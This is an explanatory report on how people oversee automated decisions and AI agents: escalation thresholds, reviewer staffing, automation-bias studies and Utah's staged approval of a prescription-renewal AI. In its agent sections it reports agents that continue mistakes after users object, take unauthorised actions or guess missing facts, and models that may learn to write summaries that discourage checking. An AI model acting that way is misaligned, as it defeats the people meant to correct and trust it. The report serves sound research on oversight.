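Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, would concentrate human attention in much the same places: before consequential steps that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects someone other than the user. They write that a checkpoint after a payment or a change to a record "records consent too late". They also warn that constant requests for approval produce fatigue and superficial consent, so a checkpoint on a harmless step weakens the important ones.

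Daniel's renewal can be reversed for a few hours, until he collects the tablets. A mistake would rarely cause a stroke, but a stroke would be irreversible. One doctor could read every renewal at 20 a day but not at 2,000, when the clinic would have to rely on the chatbot's questions to find patients like him.

High volume is a poor reason to drop prior approval when the harm is both severe and permanent. The agency can instead automate fewer cases or hire more reviewers. If it does neither, it is accepting the harm, and a senior official should have to state that in writing.

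### What should trigger an escalation

Most of these designs let some cases through without a person, so the software needs a way to recognise the cases that should stop.

The simplest trigger for handing a case to a person is a fixed rule. The software might hand over every case in which a decision would stop someone's housing payments or a patient mentions another medicine. Staff can test such rules before launch and auditors can check them later, but the rules catch only what somebody thought of in advance.

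Low confidence is another reason to hand a case to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system with two cut-offs. The software accepts cases that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. An agency could remove the lower cut-off, so that the software approves the clear cases and a person sees every likely refusal. California's law on insurance denials has roughly this effect.

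The software should also escalate unusual input or behaviour. For Ruth, that could be a payroll code that appears in none of the past claims. IMDA gives as examples an agent that opens a database outside its job, or one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The software should escalate missing information too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads documents such as bank statements and invoices, recommends separate labels for values that are missing, illegible or ambiguous. If the software records all of them as a blank, a later step may treat the blank as zero earnings.

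Finally, the person affected can ask for the case to be handed over. Ruth should be able to reach an officer without first proving that the software made a mistake, since she may be the only one who knows that the late payment was holiday pay. But she can ask in time only if the agency tells her beforehand what it intends to do and why.

These triggers all miss a mistake when the system reports high confidence, the file looks ordinary, and the person it concerns doesn't object. The agency therefore also needs to review a random sample of cases.

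### What happens after the trigger

The software should start by pausing everything that depends on the answer, which for Ruth includes the recovery of her advance.

The reviewer then needs enough information to reach an independent view. Lonkar calls this an evidence packet. It contains the system's reading, the exact source text and its location, any rule the software used to convert the text, the confidence score and the results of any consistency checks. For Ruth, the packet would include the payroll line itself, with its date and payment code, and the last day of work she declared. The packet should also give the proposed decision, the reason for the escalation, the deadline and anything the agent has already done.

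IMDA, by contrast, wants approval requests to be short and warns against long logs. A brief summary followed by the original record would probably meet both requirements, provided the record comes straight from the payroll database. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that acted may also generate the justification for its action. A summary such as "earnings after end date" would be accurate but would leave out the holiday pay.

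The case has to reach someone who can settle it. For Ruth, that is an officer who is allowed to phone the employer and overturn the refusal, not a call centre worker who can only read the decision back to her. Some cases will be too hard for the first reviewer, so a more senior person should be available to take them. A warning about the system, such as three officers reporting the same holiday pay mistake in one week, has to reach the person who can switch the system off.

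The time limit should depend on when the harm begins, which may be much sooner than the office's usual turnaround:

| | Ruth's refusal | Daniel's renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The refusal would stop her housing money | He mentions ibuprofen |
| Recipient | A benefits officer | A doctor |
| Time limit | Before her next payment date | Before his tablets run out in a week |
| Backup | A second officer after two working days | An on-call doctor after one day |
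| If nobody answers | The refusal does not take effect and payments continue | An urgent appointment, or a short supply under rules that a doctor has set in advance |

IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. This is sensible for a refusal or the deletion of a database, because doing nothing leaves things as they were. It is less safe for Daniel's renewal, because if the software denies it by default, he runs out of blood pressure tablets, and the clinic won't know he is waiting unless someone tracks unanswered cases. A person at the clinic therefore has to decide the safe default for each action before the queue fills up.

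After each review, the software should record what the reviewer did, when and why. Lonkar sorts the outcomes into machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors the reviewer accepted, correct results the reviewer changed, and cases nobody could resolve. An agency that counts only the corrections will overestimate its reviewers and set the wrong threshold for escalation.

### How likely must an error be before a person should look?

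The threshold for handing over a case comes from comparing the expected cost of accepting the system's result with the expected cost of having a person review it. Let p_A be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, and p_H the chance that the result is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. Let c be the cost of the review and L the loss from an error.

If the system acts alone, the expected loss is p_A × L. If a person reviews the case, the agency pays c and still expects to lose p_H × L. Review is the cheaper choice when

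c + p_H × L < p_A × L

Dividing by L gives the rule for escalation:

**p_A > p_H + c/L**

Lonkar derives the same rule in terms of the chance that the system is right. The rule extends the older cost-loss model, which assumes that the reviewer never errs. Under that older model, a case with a 30 percent chance of a fault is worth reviewing if the review costs 20 percent of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40 percent (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026).

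Suppose a review costs $20, an error costs $5,000 and reviewers are wrong 1 percent of the time. Then c/L is 0.4 percent and the threshold is 1.4 percent. A case with a 3 percent chance of error has an expected cost of $150 if the system acts alone and $70 if a person reviews it. At a 1.2 percent chance, the expected cost of acting alone is $60, so the review isn't worth paying for.

The loss depends on which way the system might be wrong, and a single confidence cut-off for every decision cannot account for this. If a mistaken refusal costs $5,000 and a mistaken payment costs $400, the threshold is 1.4 percent for refusals and 6 percent for payments. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in an environmental case study, where the acceptable risk is much lower on days the system predicts to be safe.

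Someone also has to put a dollar figure on Ruth losing her flat, which is uncomfortable and imprecise. The imprecision may matter less than it seems, because most of the threshold comes from the reviewer's error rate. If the true loss is $50,000 instead of $5,000, the threshold falls only from 1.4 percent to 1.04 percent. For severe harms, the agency would do better to reduce its reviewers' error rate than to argue about the dollar figure.

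The reviewer's error rate is also the easiest number to get wrong. It should be measured on the cases reviewers receive, which are harder than average. Suppose officers are right about 99 percent of ordinary claims but only 90 percent of escalated ones, while the system is right about 92 percent of the escalated ones. Sending the escalated claims to officers then produces more errors. A reviewer who always agrees with the system has the same error rate as the system, so p_A can never exceed p_H + c/L, and the agency pays $20 a case without reducing errors.

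### When the confidence score is wrong

The rule needs a calibrated estimate of p_A, meaning that, for example, about 2 percent of the cases to which the system gives a 2 percent chance of error turn out to be wrong. If the system reports a 1 percent chance when the true chance is 5 percent, the case stays below the threshold and the system acts alone, at an expected cost of $250 instead of $70. Reviewers spend time on cases that didn't need review if the system reports 5 percent when the true chance is half a percent.

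Good calibration overall can also hide a group of cases that the system always gets wrong. Suppose the system refuses 10,000 claims, reports a 1 percent chance of error for each, and gets 100 wrong. Its calibration looks perfect. But if those 100 are exactly the claims with late holiday pay, the true chance of error for Ruth is 100 percent, and her case never reaches a reviewer. The agency can find this only by checking calibration within groups of similar cases. By Lonkar's formula, it would need to check 213 decisions in a group and find no errors to show with 95 percent confidence that the group's error rate is below 1.4 percent, and more if the cases resemble one another.

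The score also has to describe the whole decision. Lonkar notes that software may be well calibrated on each word it reads but badly calibrated on the document. Scores can also go out of date. If the benefit rules change in April, a system calibrated on last year's claims may give equally high scores while being much less accurate.

An accurate score is worth this effort because it works for every kind of decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* shows that using the true probability minimizes avoidable expense at every ratio of cost to loss. The agency could use the same score for refusals and payments and change only the threshold.

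### How many reviewers does it take?

If the agency escalates 5 percent of its 8,000 daily cases, officers receive 400 a day. At six minutes each, these take 40 hours to review. Five officers on eight-hour shifts have exactly that much time, which is not enough because cases arrive unevenly and time spent waiting in the morning can't be used in the afternoon.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to teams that review AI output. The average wait depends on how busy the team is, how much the review times vary and how long a typical review takes. With random arrivals over an eight-hour day and fairly variable review times (a standard deviation equal to the mean), their formula gives these long-run averages:

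| Staffed hours a day | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 41 | 98% | 47 minutes |
| 44 | 91% | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 80% | 4 minutes |

A 47-minute wait would not hurt Ruth if her letter goes out on Thursday, but a patient waiting in a chat window would probably leave. The bigger problem is that 41 hours leaves almost no margin. If the escalation rate rises from 5 percent to 5.2 percent, the work exceeds the hours available and the queue never clears. A few long cases can also cause delays. If one review in 20 takes an hour and the rest take about three minutes, the average is still six minutes, but the waits are more than two and a half times as long.

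The 50 hours cover only time spent reviewing cases. If each officer has six hours per shift for review after breaks, training and meetings, the work takes nine officers. An outage of the payroll database could send them all 8,000 cases at once, so the agency also needs a plan for holding cases the officers can't get to.

Overloaded reviewers tend to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this is rational, because time spent on one case delays all the others. In the escalation rule, a long queue raises c, the cost of a review. If delay pushes c from $20 to $100, the threshold rises from 1.4 percent to 3 percent, and people like Ruth lose their review on the busiest days. An agency can prevent this by fixing the threshold in its written policy and treating a backlog as a reason to slow the software.

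When review hours are fixed, the agency has to rank the cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* finds that reviewing the cases closest to a 50 percent probability gets the most decisions right. That works if all errors cost the same. With the figures above, reviewing a refusal with a 3 percent chance of error saves $80 on average, while reviewing a payment with a 20 percent chance of error saves $56, so the officer should open the refusal first even though the system is more certain of it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that the best use of a fixed number of reviews is to take the cases with the largest expected savings.

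Ranking can't make up for a severe shortage of reviewers. Lonkar would set a maximum error rate and a maximum review load before testing. If no threshold meets both limits, the system does not qualify to act alone, and the agency may not relax the threshold after seeing the results.

### Agents that act faster than people can approve

Human approval takes much more time with AI agents if a person must approve every step. An agent that takes 30 steps on each of the 8,000 cases takes 240,000 steps a day. Approving them all at ten seconds each would take 667 hours, and the agent would spend most of its time waiting. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

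More staff would not fully solve the problem, because the error may not be visible in any one step. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 1 percent chance of error. Every step is below the 1.4 percent threshold, so the agent never asks for help. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Foster describes agent failures in which each decision is reasonable on its own but the sequence ends badly, as with the vending machine's discounts. So the person should see the plan before the agent starts or the result before it takes effect, and the confidence score should cover the whole chain.

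Researchers, companies and government bodies at an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 came to much the same view. Under the oversight principle from the meeting, people make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Live monitoring, batch review and other AI systems cover the steps in between. The agent's developer builds in the ability to pause for human input, and the deployer chooses where to use it. Approval requirements can then loosen as the agent proves reliable.

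Singapore's government had published its own framework in January. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first of its kind. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and it distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

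| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as a change to a database, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or deals with failures |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions later |

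Ruth's agency could let its agent collect records and pay clear claims but require an officer for refusals, the critical step. Daniel's chatbot fits the framework less well. IMDA counts final decisions in healthcare among the high-stakes actions that should have human approval, so a clinic that followed this advice closely would have a doctor approve each renewal.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight provisions of the EU AI Act suit agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. They seem right that a long chain of actions is hard to understand and reverse. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each step, so a provider could try to meet it with a few well-placed checkpoints, tight limits on the agent's access and a way to undo its actions.

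Outsiders can't easily tell whether current agents have these features. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation). The agent's use of tools was clear in 40 of them and its monitoring records in 37. Where checkpoints were placed was clear in six, recovery from a wrong action in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in one. The sample was not random, and developers may have controls that they don't publish. Still, an agency that buys an agent based on its documentation will usually learn what the agent can do but not where an officer can stop it. The agency should ask the supplier to demonstrate both, using a claim like Ruth's.

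## Do human overseers catch the system's errors?

Human overseers catch some of a system's errors but miss many. In several recent experiments, people caught between a fifth and two thirds of the mistakes researchers showed them, and also rejected some correct output. Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a working system should make, so they are only a rough guide to what Ruth's benefits agency could expect from its officers.

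### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

Suppose a system errs at rate *e*. The overseer catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

**e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

The first term covers the errors the overseer misses, and the second covers new errors the overseer creates. If Ruth's agency refuses 10,000 claims and 4 percent of the refusals are wrong, there are 400 errors. Officers who wrongly overturn 1 percent of the 9,600 correct refusals add 96 more. If they catch half of the original errors, that leaves 296 errors, or about 3.0 percent. If they catch only 20 percent, that leaves 416, or about 4.2 percent, which is worse than the 400 there would be with no overseer.

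The catch rate that officers need depends heavily on how accurate the system already is. With *f* at 1 percent:

| System's error rate | Final rate if officers catch 50% | Final rate if officers catch 20% | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 9% |
| 4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 99% |

If the system errs less than about 1 percent of the time, these officers introduce more errors than they correct, even if they catch every mistake it makes. Sending them only the riskiest cases helps because the system errs more often in those cases.

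The formula counts all errors equally, but some cost more than others, so an overseer can increase the number of errors and still reduce the harm. By the earlier figures, a mistaken refusal costs $5,000, a mistaken payment $400 and a review $20. Officers who catch only 20 percent of the wrong refusals correct 80 of them, which saves $400,000. They also make 96 mistaken payments, which cost $38,400, and the 10,000 reviews cost $200,000, so the agency saves about $160,000 overall.

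### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

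No patient depended on these ratings, and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would not stay in use for long. The experiment shows that even experts can follow bad advice, but it doesn't show how often they do at work.

Software can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Something similar could happen to Ruth if officers assume a file without a warning needs no attention.

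Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. One trial gave language model advice to 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the physicians who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

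People follow bad advice from other people too. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. So if Ruth's agency adds a second officer, that officer should probably read the file before the first officer's conclusion.

### Trials in which people and AI did better together

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were alone. Whether AI helps overall therefore depends partly on how often it is right.

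The best evidence of a benefit is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI. The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups (specificity was 98.5 percent), and cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, 54.8 percent of examinations with computer assistance found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, compared with 40.4 percent without it.

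Results are less encouraging when doctors have to reason through a whole case. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

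Sánchez suggests the difference comes from how easily a person can check the output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though it fits Ruth's case well. An officer can check "payment after end date" with a phone call, but "82 percent likely to be working" gives the officer nothing to look up.

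GPT-4's solo score also shows how an overseer can make a good system worse. A physician who rejects a correct diagnosis makes a wrongful overturn, and such overturns do more harm as models improve.

### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

Overseers may also get worse at the underlying work once software does part of it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. It compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Across 1,443 examinations, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study did not randomise patients, so a change in who came for examination could explain some of the drop. The confidence interval for the drop is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

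A Norwegian trial found no clear decline in doctors' polyp detection after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. For inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, but three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

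The studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for the doctors' careers but less so for a hospital's fallback plan, because the staff who take over when a system fails will have been using it until just before.

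### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants and earned a small sum that depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

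Some participants decided alone. Others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants who saw the generic AI's recommendations that following them could lead to discrimination, but these participants followed them just as often as the other group followed the fair AI's recommendations.

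Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. The generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, and also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. Participants often ignored both systems, although most would have earned more by always following them.

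The stakes were only a few euros, so professionals might be more careful in a real hiring round. But in follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Monitoring is also needed because an officer who reviews one refusal at a time would not see it if the software refused people of one nationality twice as often as others.

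### Evidence from child protection, the courts and welfare

Officials sometimes notice when software is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of child abuse or neglect, and hotline staff decide which to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display incorrect scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Staff may have done better than many laboratory participants because they also had information from outside the tool, including what the caller had told them.

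Errors are harder to define in court. Judges in Virginia receive scores that predict whether a person will reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending, partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. If the only aim is to prevent crime, the judges look wrong to override the scores in these cases. But many judges consider young people less culpable, and the score does not measure culpability.

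Civil servants may also be less deferential to algorithms than the medical experiments suggest. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but the civil servants in the third did not. The researchers think the recent childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade over time.

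### Overseeing AI agents

An agent's overseer has to check a series of actions as well as a result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people were asked to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, although the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

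Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So Ruth's agency should probably choose reviewers who know benefits law over those who know the software. The percentages are imprecise, though, because they come from only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The formula assumes that the overseer also corrects the error, so noticing it is not enough for it to count towards *d*.

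In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. When shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, they identified 39 percent of wrong answers as wrong and mistakenly rejected 8 percent of right ones. If these rates are used as *d* and *f*, review would reduce errors only if the agent was wrong more than about 18 percent of the time. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable.

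A checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did better, at 65 and 100 percent. But the 100 percent comes from only 12 judgments, so the true rate of wrongful rejection could plausibly be as high as 22 percent. In the third study, people using a new interface built around the checklist found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

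*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines reported incidents and finds that, in 25 of 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, the agent continued or escalated its mistake after the user objected. An officer who spots an error in Ruth's claim needs a control that stops the agent, because typing an objection may not stop it.

### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, yet the policies still reassure the public. Governments can therefore adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. For example, a benefits agency could answer every complaint about its fraud model by pointing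 out that an officer makes the final decision.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

Green's second problem depends on the first, and the evidence for the first is mixed. The Allegheny staff recognised some bad scores, and even a weak reviewer can be worthwhile if the system's errors are serious enough. But defending oversight this way requires measured values of *d* and *f*, which most agencies don't have. The defence therefore supports Green's demand for evidence, even if it weakens the case for his general pessimism about reviewers.

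In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they suddenly had to handle.

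A doctor who signs 300 renewals in an afternoon risks becoming a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's errors despite having little control over them. The best argument for requiring the signature is that somebody should answer for each decision, and a named doctor has a strong reason to be careful. This is persuasive only if the doctor has enough time to review each renewal and can refuse to sign, because otherwise the signature mostly serves to establish whom a court can blame.

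### The argument that agents degrade their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human overseers become less capable as current AI agents take on more work. In their account, good oversight takes attention, independent judgment and knowledge of the work. Agents produce more material than a person can read and repeatedly ask for approval, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. People also get less practice at the work.

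They add that if a company trains later models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, those models may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage checking.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but the researchers answer that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

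There is good support for the view that fatigue weakens human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

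The claim about lasting damage is weaker because the two colonoscopy studies disagree and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more often turn on automatic approval and more often interrupt the agent. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, though the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

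### What improves detection

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, in an experiment with 199 people. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simply showing an explanation did, but participants rated the most effective designs least favourably. Ruth's officer could read the payroll record and write down a view before seeing the proposed refusal. This takes about as long as deciding the claim by hand, so the agency might reserve it for refusals that would stop someone's housing money.

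Planted test errors address a different problem, people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching images for targets missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Wolfe and colleagues found in a 2007 follow-up that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so it can also increase false alarms. An agency that plants errors should therefore track the false alarm rate, *f*, as well as the detection rate, *d*.

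The effect of a visible failure may wear off quickly. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The effect of feedback may have lasted longer. The overall rate of fixing hidden defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their results. The study had no group without feedback, so practice could also explain the rise.

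Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors too, and suggest that reviewers who miss them get a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn it into a performance score.

The evidence for limiting workload is weaker. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept computer alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. In the programming study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Neither study tested a workload limit, and some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair. If a careful review took 11 minutes instead of six, reviewing the 400 daily escalations at Ruth's agency would take 73 staff hours a day instead of 40.

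Reducing the number of approval requests may not help by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, including seven that went beyond its instructions. One group reviewed every action. Another first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about types of action, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. The share of unauthorised actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group that set rules. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and when it did, they approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went through.

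## How can a system be given more independence in stages?

Utah is using staged authorisation for AI that prescribes drugs, loosening supervision as evidence of safety builds up. It publishes its agreements with the companies, so anyone can check what each stage requires. The stages look sensible, but the evidence for moving from one to the next is weaker than the published percentages suggest.

### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

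The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, although its heading still includes the word "draft". The agreement ran for 12 months. The Office cannot change state law, so the agreement depends on the Division's promise not to enforce parts of that law.

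As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the Division will not act against it for authorising renewals without a licence or for not following some telehealth rules. One of those rules would otherwise require the company to keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it. The Division also will not discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

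The Office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the promise to named prescribers. Once doctors stop approving each renewal, the doctor named on Daniel's renewal may never have seen his case, and the Division would not discipline the doctor for that alone. Daniel could still sue, because the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies in place. The agreement doesn't waive federal law either, though the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

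Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the AI agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. The Office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

### The checks on each renewal

Daniel's request would go through these steps:

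1. An outside service verifies his identity.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name and reads the dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, recent changes in his health, and all the medicines and supplements he takes.
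5. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict, or suggest a complication, it hands him to a doctor.

Only the fourth step is likely to reveal the ibuprofen, and it may not work because Daniel might not think of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. This check works even if the chatbot asked the wrong questions, but only if something at the counter makes the pharmacist suspicious.

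The AI can renew prescriptions only for drugs on a list attached to the agreement. The list originally had 192 entries, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The Office later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

### Doctronic's three phases

In phase one, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The signed agreement applied this to the first 250 patients.

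Under Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B, phase two covers the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review every decision after the AI has issued the renewal. Sampling starts only in phase three, when physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* incorrectly reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample in phase two, and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also has sampling begin straight after phase one.

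In phase two, a doctor who notices a problem with Daniel's renewal can phone him, perhaps before he has taken many tablets. In phase three, there is at least a 90 percent chance that no doctor ever looks at the renewal.

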